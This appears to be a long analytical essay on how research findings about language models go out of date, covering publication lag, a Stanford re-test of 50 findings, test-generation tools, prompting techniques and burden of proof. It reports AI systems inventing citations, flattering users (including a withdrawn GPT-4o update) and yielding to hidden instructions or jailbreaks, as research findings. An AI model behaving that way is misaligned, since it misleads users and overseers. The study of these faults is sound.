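Most of the delay that Gabashvili measured came before the journal received the manuscript, although critics often blame peer review. Bruno (2026), for example, argues in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* that journals receive far more manuscripts than the available reviewers can handle. In Gabashvili's 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the 494 articles published after a successor's release, 80.6% tested a model whose successor was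 already out when the manuscript arrived.

Those 299 days can include choosing a model, getting ethical approval, running the tests, writing, and rejections from other journals, and the dates don't show how long each took. Complex evaluations took no longer to reach a journal or preprint server than basic ones. Human grading made no clear difference either, though Gabashvili could classify the graders in only 40% of cases.

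Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models more than a year older than those in most other studies, and that 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. When they compared only studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than the rest. They conclude that the lag comes mainly from which models researchers choose to test, not from how long careful work takes.

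Their method can't support that conclusion. For a model family still in development, they assume that the study used the latest release available at publication. A trial that spent two years on GPT-4 and a preprint that took two weeks would therefore get the same lag if both appeared in the same quarter, so the comparison could not have detected slow trials. They also group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5 as a discontinued family, so a trial of a newer model would end up in the wrong group if the model was identified only as "ChatGPT" in the abstract.

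The Oxford trial is a counterexample to their explanation. The model was about three months old when the researchers started, and running, writing up and reviewing the study took another 537 days before publication.

### What a lag does not show

None of these audits re-ran the evaluations in the papers it covered, so they do not measure how often old findings fail when re-tested. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a finding is not necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier. The ECI does not directly measure clinical, legal or teaching ability, so a ten-point gap does not predict how well a newer model would answer a doctor's question. Gabashvili counts a model as superseded once its developer releases a successor, whether or not the successor does better on the task in the paper.

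A gap of zero is also less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers may have tested the best available model with its reasoning turned off and without tools.

### A checklist for new studies

Most proposed remedies are steps researchers can take at a particular stage of a study. Iacono recommends six practices, and Gringras and Salahshoor wrote a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. The table combines these with suggestions from the other sources.

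| Stage | What to do | Who proposes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide whether the claim is about one system at one time or about current AI | Iacono | Almost nothing |
| Planning | Choose the newest available model when registering a trial | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Fees for the best models |
| Testing | Record all seven details of the system | Iacono; Gringras and Salahshoor | Little at the time, but often impossible later |
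| Writing | Put the test dates in the title or abstract, and tie each result to its model and date | Times Higher Education; Iacono | A few words |
| Submission | Post a preprint, with data and code where possible | Gabashvili; Times Higher Education | Readers see the work before reviewers have checked it |
| Acceptance | List the models released since testing and the conclusions they might affect | Iacono | A paragraph |
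| Acceptance | If an important claim might change, re-test a small set of cases chosen in advance | Iacono | Staff time and model fees |
| After publication | Keep the original analysis, publish updates as dated versions, and say what will prompt the next one | Iacono; Gabashvili | Staff time after the project has ended |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject any paper that omits any of three VERSIO-AI items: the exact model version, the level of capability the conclusion is about, and the reasoning setting, if there is one. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Their separate specification for journals uses different criteria, the model version and the date of testing, and they acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two. There is a strong case for including the date, since missing dates are a main reason their own estimate of the gap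 is so uncertain. VERSIO-AI was still a proposal in September 2026, when they opened the current version to 60 days of public comment.

Medicine already has several such guidelines. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, requires reports of clinical trials to state the version of the algorithm. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items for studies of language models in clinical prediction. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that the existing guidelines don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers give a ready-made model a set of questions. CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, comes close to covering it. In software engineering, Baltes and colleagues published an eight-item guideline in 2025 that covers model versions, settings, prompts and logs.

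Researchers most often report the details that are easy to provide. Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 papers in leading medical journals against the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries, 49.1% gave the exact prompts and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that half of randomised trials do not specify the model version, but they searched only titles and abstracts, so some of those trials may give it in the methods section.

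Re-testing before publication is much rarer than reporting the version. Only three of the 40 papers Iacono examined had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. He thinks a full re-run after every release would cost too much and often be unnecessary, so he suggests re-running a small set of cases, such as borderline or safety-critical ones. Nobody yet knows whether a small set predicts the result of a full re-run. Iacono has followed his own advice as far as the subject allows, by listing two Google models released after his data cutoff, explaining why they don't affect his findings, and setting a date for review.

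Preprints are already common and bring results out sooner. In Iacono's sample, the newest model was typically 56 days old in preprints and 395 days old in journal articles. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 2.91 points for papers on the preprint server arXiv and 12.63 for journal papers. Part of this difference may come from who posts preprints and what they study. Posting quickly also does not guarantee a recent model. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested only models that were at least 455 days old. According to Times Higher Education, teachers and administrators notice preprints less than journal articles. The Oxford team's preprint had been public for ten months when Roose objected to the journal version.

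The more ambitious proposals remain untested. Gabashvili suggests releasing the code, outputs and model details as dated versions before review, but did not study whether this helps. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to the best models, but do not estimate the effect. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model. That would keep a long trial up to date but divide the participants between models. The Oxford trial had about 325 people in each group, so a replacement halfway through would have left roughly 160 per group for each version.

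## How often findings survive on newer models

To estimate how often old findings change on newer models, Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and posted the results on 2 November 2026. They used 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. These included large and small models, both closed and open-weight.

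By the end of September 2026, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. A finding that has "expired" in this technical sense can still be true of some current models.

### How the Stanford study reaches a verdict

For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original set-up on the newer models and compared the results with the original paper. They call the comparison the relative effect size, e:

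e = effect in the newer models ÷ effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, 0 means it has disappeared, and a negative value means it has reversed. They fitted a trend line for e against model release date and read off its value at 30 September 2026. If that value was one fifth or less, they classed the finding as expired and estimated when the line had crossed one fifth.

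Queen and Zou's case study is about fabricated citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave newer models the same requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rarely made up a citation, though some other models still did, and the finding counts as expired. Turner notes that the rate for frontier models is now at or near zero, but adds that any rate above zero is too high.

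If the effect here is the share of fake citations, one fifth of it is 11%. The finding would then count as expired even if a typical new model still invented one citation in ten, which would still be a problem for anyone checking a bibliography. The best models invent far fewer, but readers can't tell that from the verdict alone.

### What faded and what lasted

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
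| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters; getting arithmetic wrong in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; abandoning a correct answer when challenged; leaking private details from meeting summaries |
| Weakened | 17 | The reversal curse; failing questions that require combining two facts; losing track of instructions over several turns; social biases; inventing names of software packages; obeying instructions hidden in a document |
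| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | Favouring their own output when judging; praising whatever the user prefers; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

One expired finding had reversed. Models once preferred abstracts written by AI, and the fitted trend now points the other way.

Most of the findings that no longer hold are failures on tasks with a right answer. Developers can grade these answers automatically and train the next model on the grades. Preferences are harder to grade, and training can even reward a fault that pleases users. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, includes both kinds of failure. The finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged no longer holds, but their tendency to match their praise to the user's preferences has grown stronger. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the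 model had begun to praise almost any idea. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings in training.

The finding about random numbers fits this explanation less well, since a simple statistical test can detect the fault. Developers may have had little reason to fix it, because a model that can run code can get random numbers from a program.

Queen and Zou also count verdicts by research area. Five of nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of eleven about sycophancy and deception. Of ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three (30%) persisted or grew stronger, compared with eight of the other 40 findings (20%). This only weakly supports the idea that faults of judgment last longer, because a single different verdict among the ten would have closed the gap or doubled it.

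### How long an expired finding had lasted

The subtitle of Turner's post, "Most claims about LLMs don’t hold up a few months after publication", exaggerates the result. Fewer than half of the findings had expired, and those took more than a year on average to expire. Queen and Zou themselves say that most findings no longer held, or had become much weaker, within 15 months.

Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report on the study in the Russian magazine TechInsider, gives an average of about 16 months before a finding expired. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after a paper described the behavior, but their stereotyped descriptions of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

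Even 16 months is too short an estimate of how long findings last, because the average includes only findings that have already expired and leaves out the other 28. The original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, so a finding from November 2025 could count towards the average only if it expired within at most ten months, before the study's end date. A better measure would be the share of findings that still hold after a fixed time. A chart in Gubailovsky's article puts that share at about 60% after two years, but the chart is credited to Claude Opus 5.5, so the number needs checking against the study's data.

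### What the percentages can support

Fifty findings is a small sample. If Queen and Zou had drawn them at random from all published findings about language models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that had expired would run from 31% to 58%. For the nine reasoning findings alone, it would run from 27% to 81%.

The sample wasn't random, though, and the selection probably matters more than the sample size. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and nearly all the examples they name are faults. Once a failure such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" becomes famous, developers have a reason to train it away, and they may fix the well-known example without fixing the underlying weakness. Testing the model on less familiar words would help show whether the weakness remains, which repeating the original prompts can't do.

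Some well-known effects will also have been overestimated by chance, because papers that report large, surprising effects tend to attract citations. These effects would shrink in a second test even if the model had not changed. Repeating the study on the original model guards against this, and Queen and Zou did carry out reproduction checks. Once a developer has retired the original model, nobody can tell whether later training fixed a fault or the first study exaggerated it.

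Both effects would make well-known faults fade faster than ordinary ones. A little-known weakness in how a model handles tenancy law, for example, may last longer than these figures suggest because fewer people are trying to fix it.

A trend line also hides exceptions. Queen and Zou state that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some models. Suppose four of five new models invent no citations and the fifth invents 40% of them. The average is 8%, below the 11% threshold, so the finding has expired, but anyone using the fifth model still has nearly the problem that Walters and Wilder described. The panel mixes large and small models, so this could easily happen to someone who uses a cheap one. Because the verdict describes the general direction of the field, a hospital or law firm also needs the result for the model it has bought.

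### What automated tests leave out

Queen and Zou measured how models respond to set prompts. The number of fake citations in published papers also depends on how many people ask for citations, which models they use and whether anyone checks the output. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

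This is consistent with the Stanford result, because Yin's estimate is for 2025 and the models that Queen and Zou single out as rarely inventing citations are more recent. But the rate at which models invent citations could keep falling while the total number of fakes keeps rising. If models invent citations a fifth as often and people request ten times as many, the number of fakes doubles, so the harm can grow even when models rarely invent citations.

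Short tests can also miss faults that appear only in long conversations. University of Arizona News, in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, describes an assessment of seven models that found limitations that "might go undetected during one-off interactions". A model that keeps its answer when a user objects once may still give way after a long argument. The finding that models abandon correct answers has therefore expired only for the kind of challenge used in the original test. A company whose customers argue with its chatbot for half an hour should test that separately.

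The largest gap in the evidence is about effects on people. Iacono expects findings about these effects to outlast capability rankings but did not measure whether they do. The Stanford figures don't show this either, so the 44% expiry rate is not a sound basis for estimating the chance that the Oxford trial's result has changed.

### When plain prompting overtakes a specialised tool

Many papers claim that a new method beats an existing one, and an update can undermine that claim in a way that the Stanford verdicts don't capture. Turner mentions OpenScholar, a system for summarising scientific literature, which was better at avoiding fake citations than GPT-4o, the frontier model used in the comparison. Such an advantage can disappear even if the method works as well as before, because a newer model may do just as well without it.

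Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, looked for this in tools that write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of software behaves correctly. They chose four tools, originally evaluated on older models such as GPT-3.5:

- HITS splits each method, or small unit of code, into slices and writes tests for each slice.
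- SymPrompt works out the possible paths through the code and requests a test for each.
- TestSpark adds related code to the prompt.
- CoverUp measures which lines the first tests missed and asks for more.

The researchers compared the four tools with a plain prompt that gave the model the code and asked for tests covering all of it. If the tests failed, the model received the error messages and had up to five attempts at repair, as it did with the four tools. The researchers tested both approaches on six complete Java projects, with 393 classes and 3,657 methods. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini. Line and branch coverage are the shares of the code's lines and decision branches that the tests run, and the mutation score is the share of deliberately inserted errors they catch.

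| Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 49.95% | 35.33% | 33.82% | 11,718 |
| HITS | 42.43% | 29.49% | 27.97% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 40.95% | 27.19% | 28.40% | 8,413 |
| CoverUp | 38.85% | 25.11% | 26.26% | 12,264 |
| TestSpark | 23.65% | 16.48% | 13.88% | 7,963 |

The plain prompt also came first on all three measures with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. HITS's line coverage rose from 42.43% to 48.48% with DeepSeek V3, but the plain prompt reached 59.82%, so HITS fell further behind. Someone who looked only at HITS's scores would think the tool was getting better with stronger models, and could install it without knowing that it no longer added anything over the plain prompt.

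The DeepSeek comparison has two weaknesses. DeepSeek's training data ran to December 2024 and may have included all six projects, and HITS made fewer requests with DeepSeek than with GPT-4o-mini. Memorisation is less likely to explain the GPT-4o-mini result, because two of the three projects where the plain prompt had the best line coverage dated from after that model's training data ended.

The plain prompt's lead also varied by project. On one project CoverUp covered 84.05% of lines and the plain prompt 49.91%, while on another the plain prompt covered 45.55% and none of the tools passed 16%. Weighting each project equally shrinks the plain prompt's lead over HITS from 7.5 percentage points to 2.6. Konstantinou and colleagues claim only that the tools are no more effective than plain prompting, which their data support better than the claim that plain prompting is clearly superior. SymPrompt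 still has the advantage of needing about 28% fewer requests.

It is harder to tell why the tools lost their advantage. The re-test used newer models, but it also used whole projects, whereas earlier studies had picked individual classes. The researchers also suspected that the earlier studies had compared the tools with weak prompts. A plain prompt with five repair attempts might have matched the tools on GPT-3.5 too, in which case the original claims were weak from the start and the weakness only became apparent with newer models. Running the tools and the plain prompt on GPT-3.5, on the same six projects, would have shown whether this was so.

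The same experiment that overturned a ranking also confirmed that many generated tests still do not compile or pass. On average across the three models, about 18% of the tests written for individual methods did not compile, and only 59% ran and passed. The developers of HITS had originally reported a similar passing rate.

### Prompting techniques on old and new models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, did run older and newer models side by side. They wanted to know whether well-known ways of wording a request still help, and measured each technique against a plain request to the same model:

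gain = success rate with the technique − success rate with a plain request

Comparing a technique's gain on an old model with its gain on a newer one separates the technique's value from the models' general improvement. Suppose worked examples raise an old model's score from 40% to 50%, and its successor scores 70% with or without them. The score with examples has risen by 20 points, but the gain from them has fallen from 10 points to zero.

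The tasks were 218 Python functions from a dataset that Khojah and colleagues built for a 2025 study. Rudyk and colleagues tested the plain request and four other prompting techniques. Few-shot prompting gives the model two worked examples. Chain-of-thought prompting tells it to reason step by step. Contrastive chain-of-thought adds examples of bad reasoning, which the researchers made by shuffling the variables and numbers in good explanations. The fourth technique, adapted from program-of-thought, tells the model to express its reasoning in code. Six models answered every prompt three times each, giving 19,620 answers. The researchers checked the answers by running tests on the code.

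| Older model | Newer model | What happened to the gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Shrank, and in some cases became negative |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Remained substantial for few-shot and contrastive prompting |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | Remained for contrastive prompting, shrank for chain-of-thought and program-of-thought |

Rudyk and colleagues suggest that the newer GPT model had learned to do by default what the prompts used to make models do. They cite an earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which models with built-in reasoning often did as well or better with a plain request. Most frontier models now have built-in reasoning, so these prompting techniques may help them even less than they helped GPT-4o.

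Some of the three pairs are better tests of an update than others. Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Mistral 7B, so that comparison changes both the version and the size. The Qwen models are the same size and half a version apart, and the gains lasted in that pair. The size of the jump in ability may matter more than how much time has passed, but with only three pairs this is a guess.

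Rudyk and colleagues' study is a limited re-test of Khojah and colleagues' work. The original study had already included GPT-4o, the newer model in the GPT pair. It had also found that only few-shot prompting and giving the model the function's signature (its name and expected inputs) clearly improved correctness. Rudyk and colleagues didn't test giving the signature, so their study doesn't show whether that still helps on the newer models.

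They chose older models partly to avoid contamination. The parent dataset appeared in February 2024, and a model trained later might have had the answers in its training data. Anyone re-testing a public benchmark faces the same choice, because readers care most about the newest models, which are also the most likely to have been trained on the questions. Konstantinou and colleagues avoided this problem for GPT-4o-mini by adding recent projects, but that works only until the next model's training data includes those projects.

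### Observed persistence by type of claim

The table lists the existing counts. Its intervals assume a random sample, which Queen and Zou did not have, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Type of claim | Evidence | What happened on newer models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known faults of all kinds | Queen and Zou, 50 findings | 44% expired | 31–58% |
| The same 50 findings | Queen and Zou | 22% persisted or strengthened | 13–35% |
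| Failures of reasoning | Queen and Zou, 9 findings | 56% expired | 27–81% |
| Sycophancy and deception | Queen and Zou, 11 findings | 55% expired | 28–79% |
| Faults of models as judges and raters | Queen and Zou, 10 findings | 30% persisted or strengthened | 11–60% |
| A tool beats plain prompting | Konstantinou and colleagues, 4 tools | None kept an overall lead in effectiveness | Too few to estimate |
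| A prompting technique improves results | Rudyk and colleagues, 3 pairs of models | Shrank for GPT, lasted for Qwen, mixed for Mistral | Too few to estimate |
| A typical error remains common | Konstantinou and colleagues, 1 pattern | Persisted | Too few to estimate |
| Effects on people or institutions | No comparable set of re-tests | Unknown | None |

The first two rows can serve as a starting estimate for a narrow group of claims. If a 2024 paper reports a well-known fault in how models answer set prompts, and nobody has re-tested it, the chance that the fault has largely gone from typical new models is a little under one half. The chance that it has at least weakened is nearly four in five, since 39 of the 50 findings had weakened or largely gone.

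That estimate should vary with the finding. One published last month is more likely to hold than most of the 50 because it has had much less time to become outdated. Faults probably last longer if they are obscure or if users enjoy them. The narrower rows are too uncertain to justify different starting figures for reasoning and sycophancy. The evidence on whether methods keep their advantage over plain prompting is limited, but it is discouraging enough that a buyer should ask for a comparison on the model they intend to use. The consequences of a wrong guess matter too. Susceptibility to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, is among the weakened findings, but a weakness reduced by half can still be enough for an attacker.

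## Deciding who owes evidence

Few older findings have been retested, so most disputes about them are over who has to supply the missing evidence. A critic says the company should show that its new model is better, and the company says the critic should have tested the new model before complaining, so neither has to do the work as long as the other refuses.

### Burden of proof and presumption

In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1988) defined a burden of proof as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. He argued that without one, the two sides could argue about a controversial issue forever. Four things set the burden before the discussion starts: what each person is trying to prove, the rules they have agreed on, how plausible each view was to begin with, and special considerations such as safety.

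The usual default is the legal maxim "He who asserts must prove". It applies to questions too, because a question can contain an assertion. In one of Walton's examples, a member of parliament asks why her constituents face "savage and unacceptable cutbacks", and the government replies that it is doing its best to retrain people. By replying this way, the government concedes that the cuts are savage, although she gave no evidence that they are. Similarly, someone who asks "Why does anyone still cite a study of outdated models?" is implicitly claiming that newer models would give a different result, and should have to support that claim.

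A presumption moves the burden of proof to the other side. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (Walton, 2009) describes a presumption as an inference from a fact and a rule. For example, if someone has been missing without explanation for seven years, a court with a legal rule for such cases presumes that the person is dead until someone produces evidence to the contrary.

Both sides of the dispute over old studies make this kind of inference. One side starts from the old finding and assumes that new models usually keep the faults of old ones. The other starts from the release of a successor and assumes that successors usually fix such faults. Neither assumption is reliable, since most of the findings that Queen and Zou re-tested had weakened but fewer than half had expired.

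The burden can also move during a discussion. Walton, following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, distinguishes the burden of supporting the original claim, which stays with whoever made it, from the burden of replying, which passes back and forth. In a murder trial, the prosecution may prove that the defendant killed someone deliberately. The defence then calls a witness who saw the victim attack with a knife, and the prosecution calls another who says the defendant had time to run away. Each side has to answer the other's evidence, but the prosecution still has to prove the crime.

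### When nobody has re-tested a finding

Arguing from ignorance means treating a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. People do this when they say that a finding still holds because nobody has shown that newer models do better, or that it no longer holds because nobody has shown that newer models still fail.

Walton explains when such arguments are reasonable. If the FBI investigates a man thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy, it can tentatively conclude that he isn't one, because it would probably have found something if he were. A lack of evidence therefore supports a conclusion only if people have looked for that evidence. If five teams had repeated the Oxford trial on newer models and none had found a gap between the models and their users, that would be good evidence that the gap had closed. Nobody appears to have repeated it, so the lack of a re-test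 supports neither side.

Decisions are different because people often have to act before they know. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should treat it as loaded and then check, but this precaution is not evidence that the gun is loaded. A hospital can likewise keep an untested chatbot away from patients without claiming that the chatbot is dangerous.

*Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance* (2019) concludes that Walton's close link between presumptions and arguments from ignorance is unsupported, or at best holds only for practical matters. This objection doesn't undermine the hospital's reasoning, because the hospital is deciding what to do rather than what to believe.

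### "The study stands until a re-test overturns it"

People who defend an old study often say that the researchers at least tested something, whereas the critic is guessing about a model nobody has examined. If critics didn't have to support their doubts, a company could dismiss any study by pointing to a release date. Requiring a re-test makes the critic gather evidence too. This view has a precedent in Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop and writer on rhetoric, who held that the presumption favours prevailing opinion.

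One approach is to assume that a result from one setting holds in others unless someone gives a compelling reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Julian Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, calls this simple induction and cites Post and colleagues (2013) as an example from medical research. It sometimes works well. For example, nobody needs a new trial of parachutes for each group of patients, because the effect is so large that differences in bone strength hardly matter.

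Reiss argues that a general rule of carrying results over unless there is reason for doubt is either empty or unreliable. If any reason is enough, the rule is empty, because two settings always differ in some way. If the reason must be compelling, people will carry over many results that don't hold, because compelling reasons are rare before anyone has studied the new setting. In AI, requiring a compelling reason would have let people say of each new model that it invented more than half its citations, as ChatGPT did in 2023, until someone tested it.

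Sean Trott adds in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the less people know about a new setting, the fewer differences they can name, so ignorance makes it easier to extrapolate to it. This is a serious problem with closed models, because developers often don't disclose what they changed.

A defender who replies that the new model is similar enough to the old one for the result to carry over faces a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers use a substitute, such as a rat, only when they can't learn enough by studying the target directly. But to know that the rat is a good substitute for a human, they need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. Critics of animal research say this requires detailed knowledge of the same effect in humans that the rats were supposed to reveal, which would make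 the rat study unnecessary.

Steel's solution is to compare selected steps in the process instead of all of it. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice, and testing them on people would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to the effect on humans. Steel's method works best when it compares late steps, because earlier differences usually show up there.

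With AI models, the circle is often easy to avoid. If the old study used a set of written questions and the new model is publicly available, someone can ask it the same questions. The circle matters more for studies that need human participants and for rules that will apply to models nobody has built yet.

The Oxford trial shows how far Steel's method could be applied. In the trial, a person described the symptoms, the model replied, and the person decided what to do. A researcher could check the second step with little effort by sending the 2024 participants' opening messages to a current model and counting how often it asked for the missing details. The last step matters just as much, but checking it requires human participants. Reiss's main objection to Steel is that researchers rarely understand such processes well enough, especially in the social sciences. Bean and colleagues at least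 had transcripts that showed where the process failed.

### "The study lapses when a major successor appears"

Vinay Prasad came close to this view when he called a paper obsolete because its latest tests were four months old. The political scientist Kevin Munger provides the best theoretical case for it, although he doesn't go that far himself. His *Knowledge Decays* (2019) defines temporal validity as a form of external validity in which the setting of interest is in the future. People always use research after it has ended, so every practical use of a study depends on temporal validity.

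He starts from a standard method for applying the results of one experiment somewhere else. Researchers sort people into types, measure the effect on each type, and reweight the results to match the new setting:

effect in the new setting = sum over all types of (effect on that type in the study × share of that type in the new setting)

Suppose that, in a study of one town, a training course raised weekly pay by £10 for younger workers and £30 for older ones. In a second town, where three-quarters of the workers are older, the expected gain is 0.25 × £10 + 0.75 × £30 = £25. This calculation works only if the study included every type of person in the second town, the towns do not differ in other ways that affect the result, and the course is the same in both.

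Munger argues that time brings in new types of people. Research on government censorship from before the mid-2000s included nobody with a smartphone. Once enough people had camera phones and internet access, censorship no longer worked as it had, and reweighting the old data could not have predicted the change. A model update causes a more direct problem because it changes the treatment itself. Even if the same people took part again, they would be using a different chatbot.

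Munger applied the argument to experiments Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one, researchers replaced some users' recommended posts with posts in chronological order. Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021, before the results came out in 2023. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger called the study "already historical" and said that nobody could replicate it.

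Old results still have some value, however. Munger accepts that some knowledge must carry over, and that people have to judge which past situation is most like the new one. He also says that other sources of error matter more for most questions in social science. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) reply in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* that background knowledge can help apply findings to new settings, and that researchers sometimes have to rely on it. In the Oxford trial, for example, knowing that people left out important symptoms is more useful for predicting a new model's results than knowing the percentages. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* offers another alternative to a cut-off date by calculating limits on how much an estimate's uncertainty grows over time.

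The worst consequence of letting studies lapse is that AI would become almost impossible to criticise. Gabashvili found that nearly all evaluations now appear after the developer has released a successor, so they would lapse on the day of publication. The developer would also control when studies lapse, since it decides when to release a model and whether to call it a major one. If people applied the rule evenly, favourable results would lapse too. A hospital that had approved a chatbot after a successful trial would have to withdraw it at the next update.

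Researchers in health technology assessment, which advises health services on which treatments are worth paying for, have known about this problem for decades. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* quotes Buxton's law, named after the economist Martin Buxton: "It is always too early, until suddenly, it is too late". A proper assessment needs many patients, so early on there is too little evidence. By the time there is enough, doctors may already have adopted the treatment widely. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* of surgical trials gives keyhole gallbladder removal as the classic case, where randomised trials came only after much of the profession was convinced.

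AI makes the first half of Buxton's law worse, because every new release gives someone a reason to say that the last evaluation came too early. How reasonable that objection is depends on the kind of study. Mark Rubin's *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions* quotes a later paper by Munger on how fast researchers can experiment relative to how fast what they study changes. A team can run an automated set of questions on a new model within days, so it is fair to ask for current results. A trial like Oxford's takes far too long to keep up with releases.

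Medicine has responded by starting evaluations earlier and accepting provisional conclusions. The surgical review cites Chalmers, who argued for randomising patients from the first operation. NICE, which advises the health service in England, now makes early recommendations on some new technologies and says what further evidence it needs. *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary by one of the groups that assess evidence for NICE, describes this approach as useful for picking out strong candidates and rejecting weak ones, but not for borderline cases. A regulator could similarly base a provisional rule on an old AI study and state what test result would change the rule.

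### "Whoever makes the claim must support it"

A third view puts the burden of evidence on anyone who makes a claim about today's systems, whichever side they are on. Iacono, who holds a version of this view, thinks a newer model does not cancel the old result but does change what researchers have to show to generalise from old models to current ones. Someone who writes that chatbots are bad at medicine needs evidence about current chatbots, and so does a company that says its current chatbot is good at it.

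Reiss, a philosopher of science, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks researchers should start with a hypothesis about the system they care about and ask what evidence would establish it, instead of asking how far an experiment generalises. For a hospital, the hypothesis might be that patients who use this year's version of a particular chatbot will recognise an emergency. The Oxford trial would be one piece of evidence, along with tests of the new model and a small trial with the hospital's own patients.

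Of these views, this one gives the fairest rule for what people may say. It treats good and bad news alike, and people can honestly avoid having to provide evidence by adding a date and a model name to their claims.

The rule that whoever makes a claim owes evidence for it has two weaknesses. First, people can avoid it by implying a claim, as when someone says only that the models were old and leaves the audience to conclude that the problem has gone. Second, it gives no guidance when neither side can support its claim but somebody still has to decide. If the critic can't afford a trial and the company publishes nothing, both may have to stay silent while millions of people go on using the product.

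### "Whoever has the data and creates the risk must supply the evidence"

Julia Powles, a UCLA law professor, supports independent checks on these grounds. She told Axios that relying on companies' internal checks had made the industry "paradigmatically reckless" and created "enormous power asymmetries" between AI companies and those who study them, regulate them or seek redress from them. Powles did not propose a rule about burden of proof, but her argument leads naturally to one. If only the developer can answer a question quickly, and other people will suffer if the answer is bad, the developer should have to answer it.

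Walton's account supports the part about risk by describing a principle of taking the safer course when there is danger and uncertainty. For example, an emergency doctor assumes that a patient's life is at risk until it is clear that it isn't. Iacono applies a milder version to research, in which the effort spent updating a claim should depend partly on what is at stake.

AI developers have far more resources for testing their models than outside researchers do. Munger wrote in 2019 that technology companies could run thousands of experiments with millions of people, and that academic research had not kept up with what the companies were secretly learning. An AI developer can compare its old and new models before releasing the new one, while outside researchers have to wait for the release, find money, get ethical approval and recruit people. The developer can also retire the old model, which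 prevents outsiders from reproducing the original result. Iacono lists a model's retirement among the events that should prompt a review of a claim, and ideally the review would happen before the model becomes unavailable.

However, a company's fix within weeks may help users more than a careful paper about the fault two years later. Axios notes that companies seem eager to train their models in response to criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken openly about fixing ChatGPT after lawsuits alleged that it had contributed to suicides, and Elon Musk suggested that xAI would deal with Grok's antisemitic language. Finlayson similarly said that companies spend their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems" and not on academic research.

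But a promise to fix a fault doesn't show whether the fix worked. In both of Axios's examples, the companies were also responding to outside complaints, which supports Powles's case for independent scrutiny.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold some things from outsiders. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes privacy as a problem for both sides, since a developer wants to protect its model and an evaluator may need to keep test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. The paper finds existing arrangements especially poor at protecting evaluators, and it explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might help. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason to have an independent group run the test under controlled conditions rather than skip it.

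This view also has limits. There can be risks on both sides, since withholding a good medical chatbot harms people who can't see a doctor. And if risk alone put the burden of proof on a company, anyone could make an alarming accusation without evidence and demand that the company disprove it.

A workable arrangement combines the last two views. People who make claims about current systems should have to support them. When there isn't enough evidence to settle a question, what to do in the meantime should depend on the stakes, and those with access to the data should have to run the next test.

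### What "the new version is better" must include

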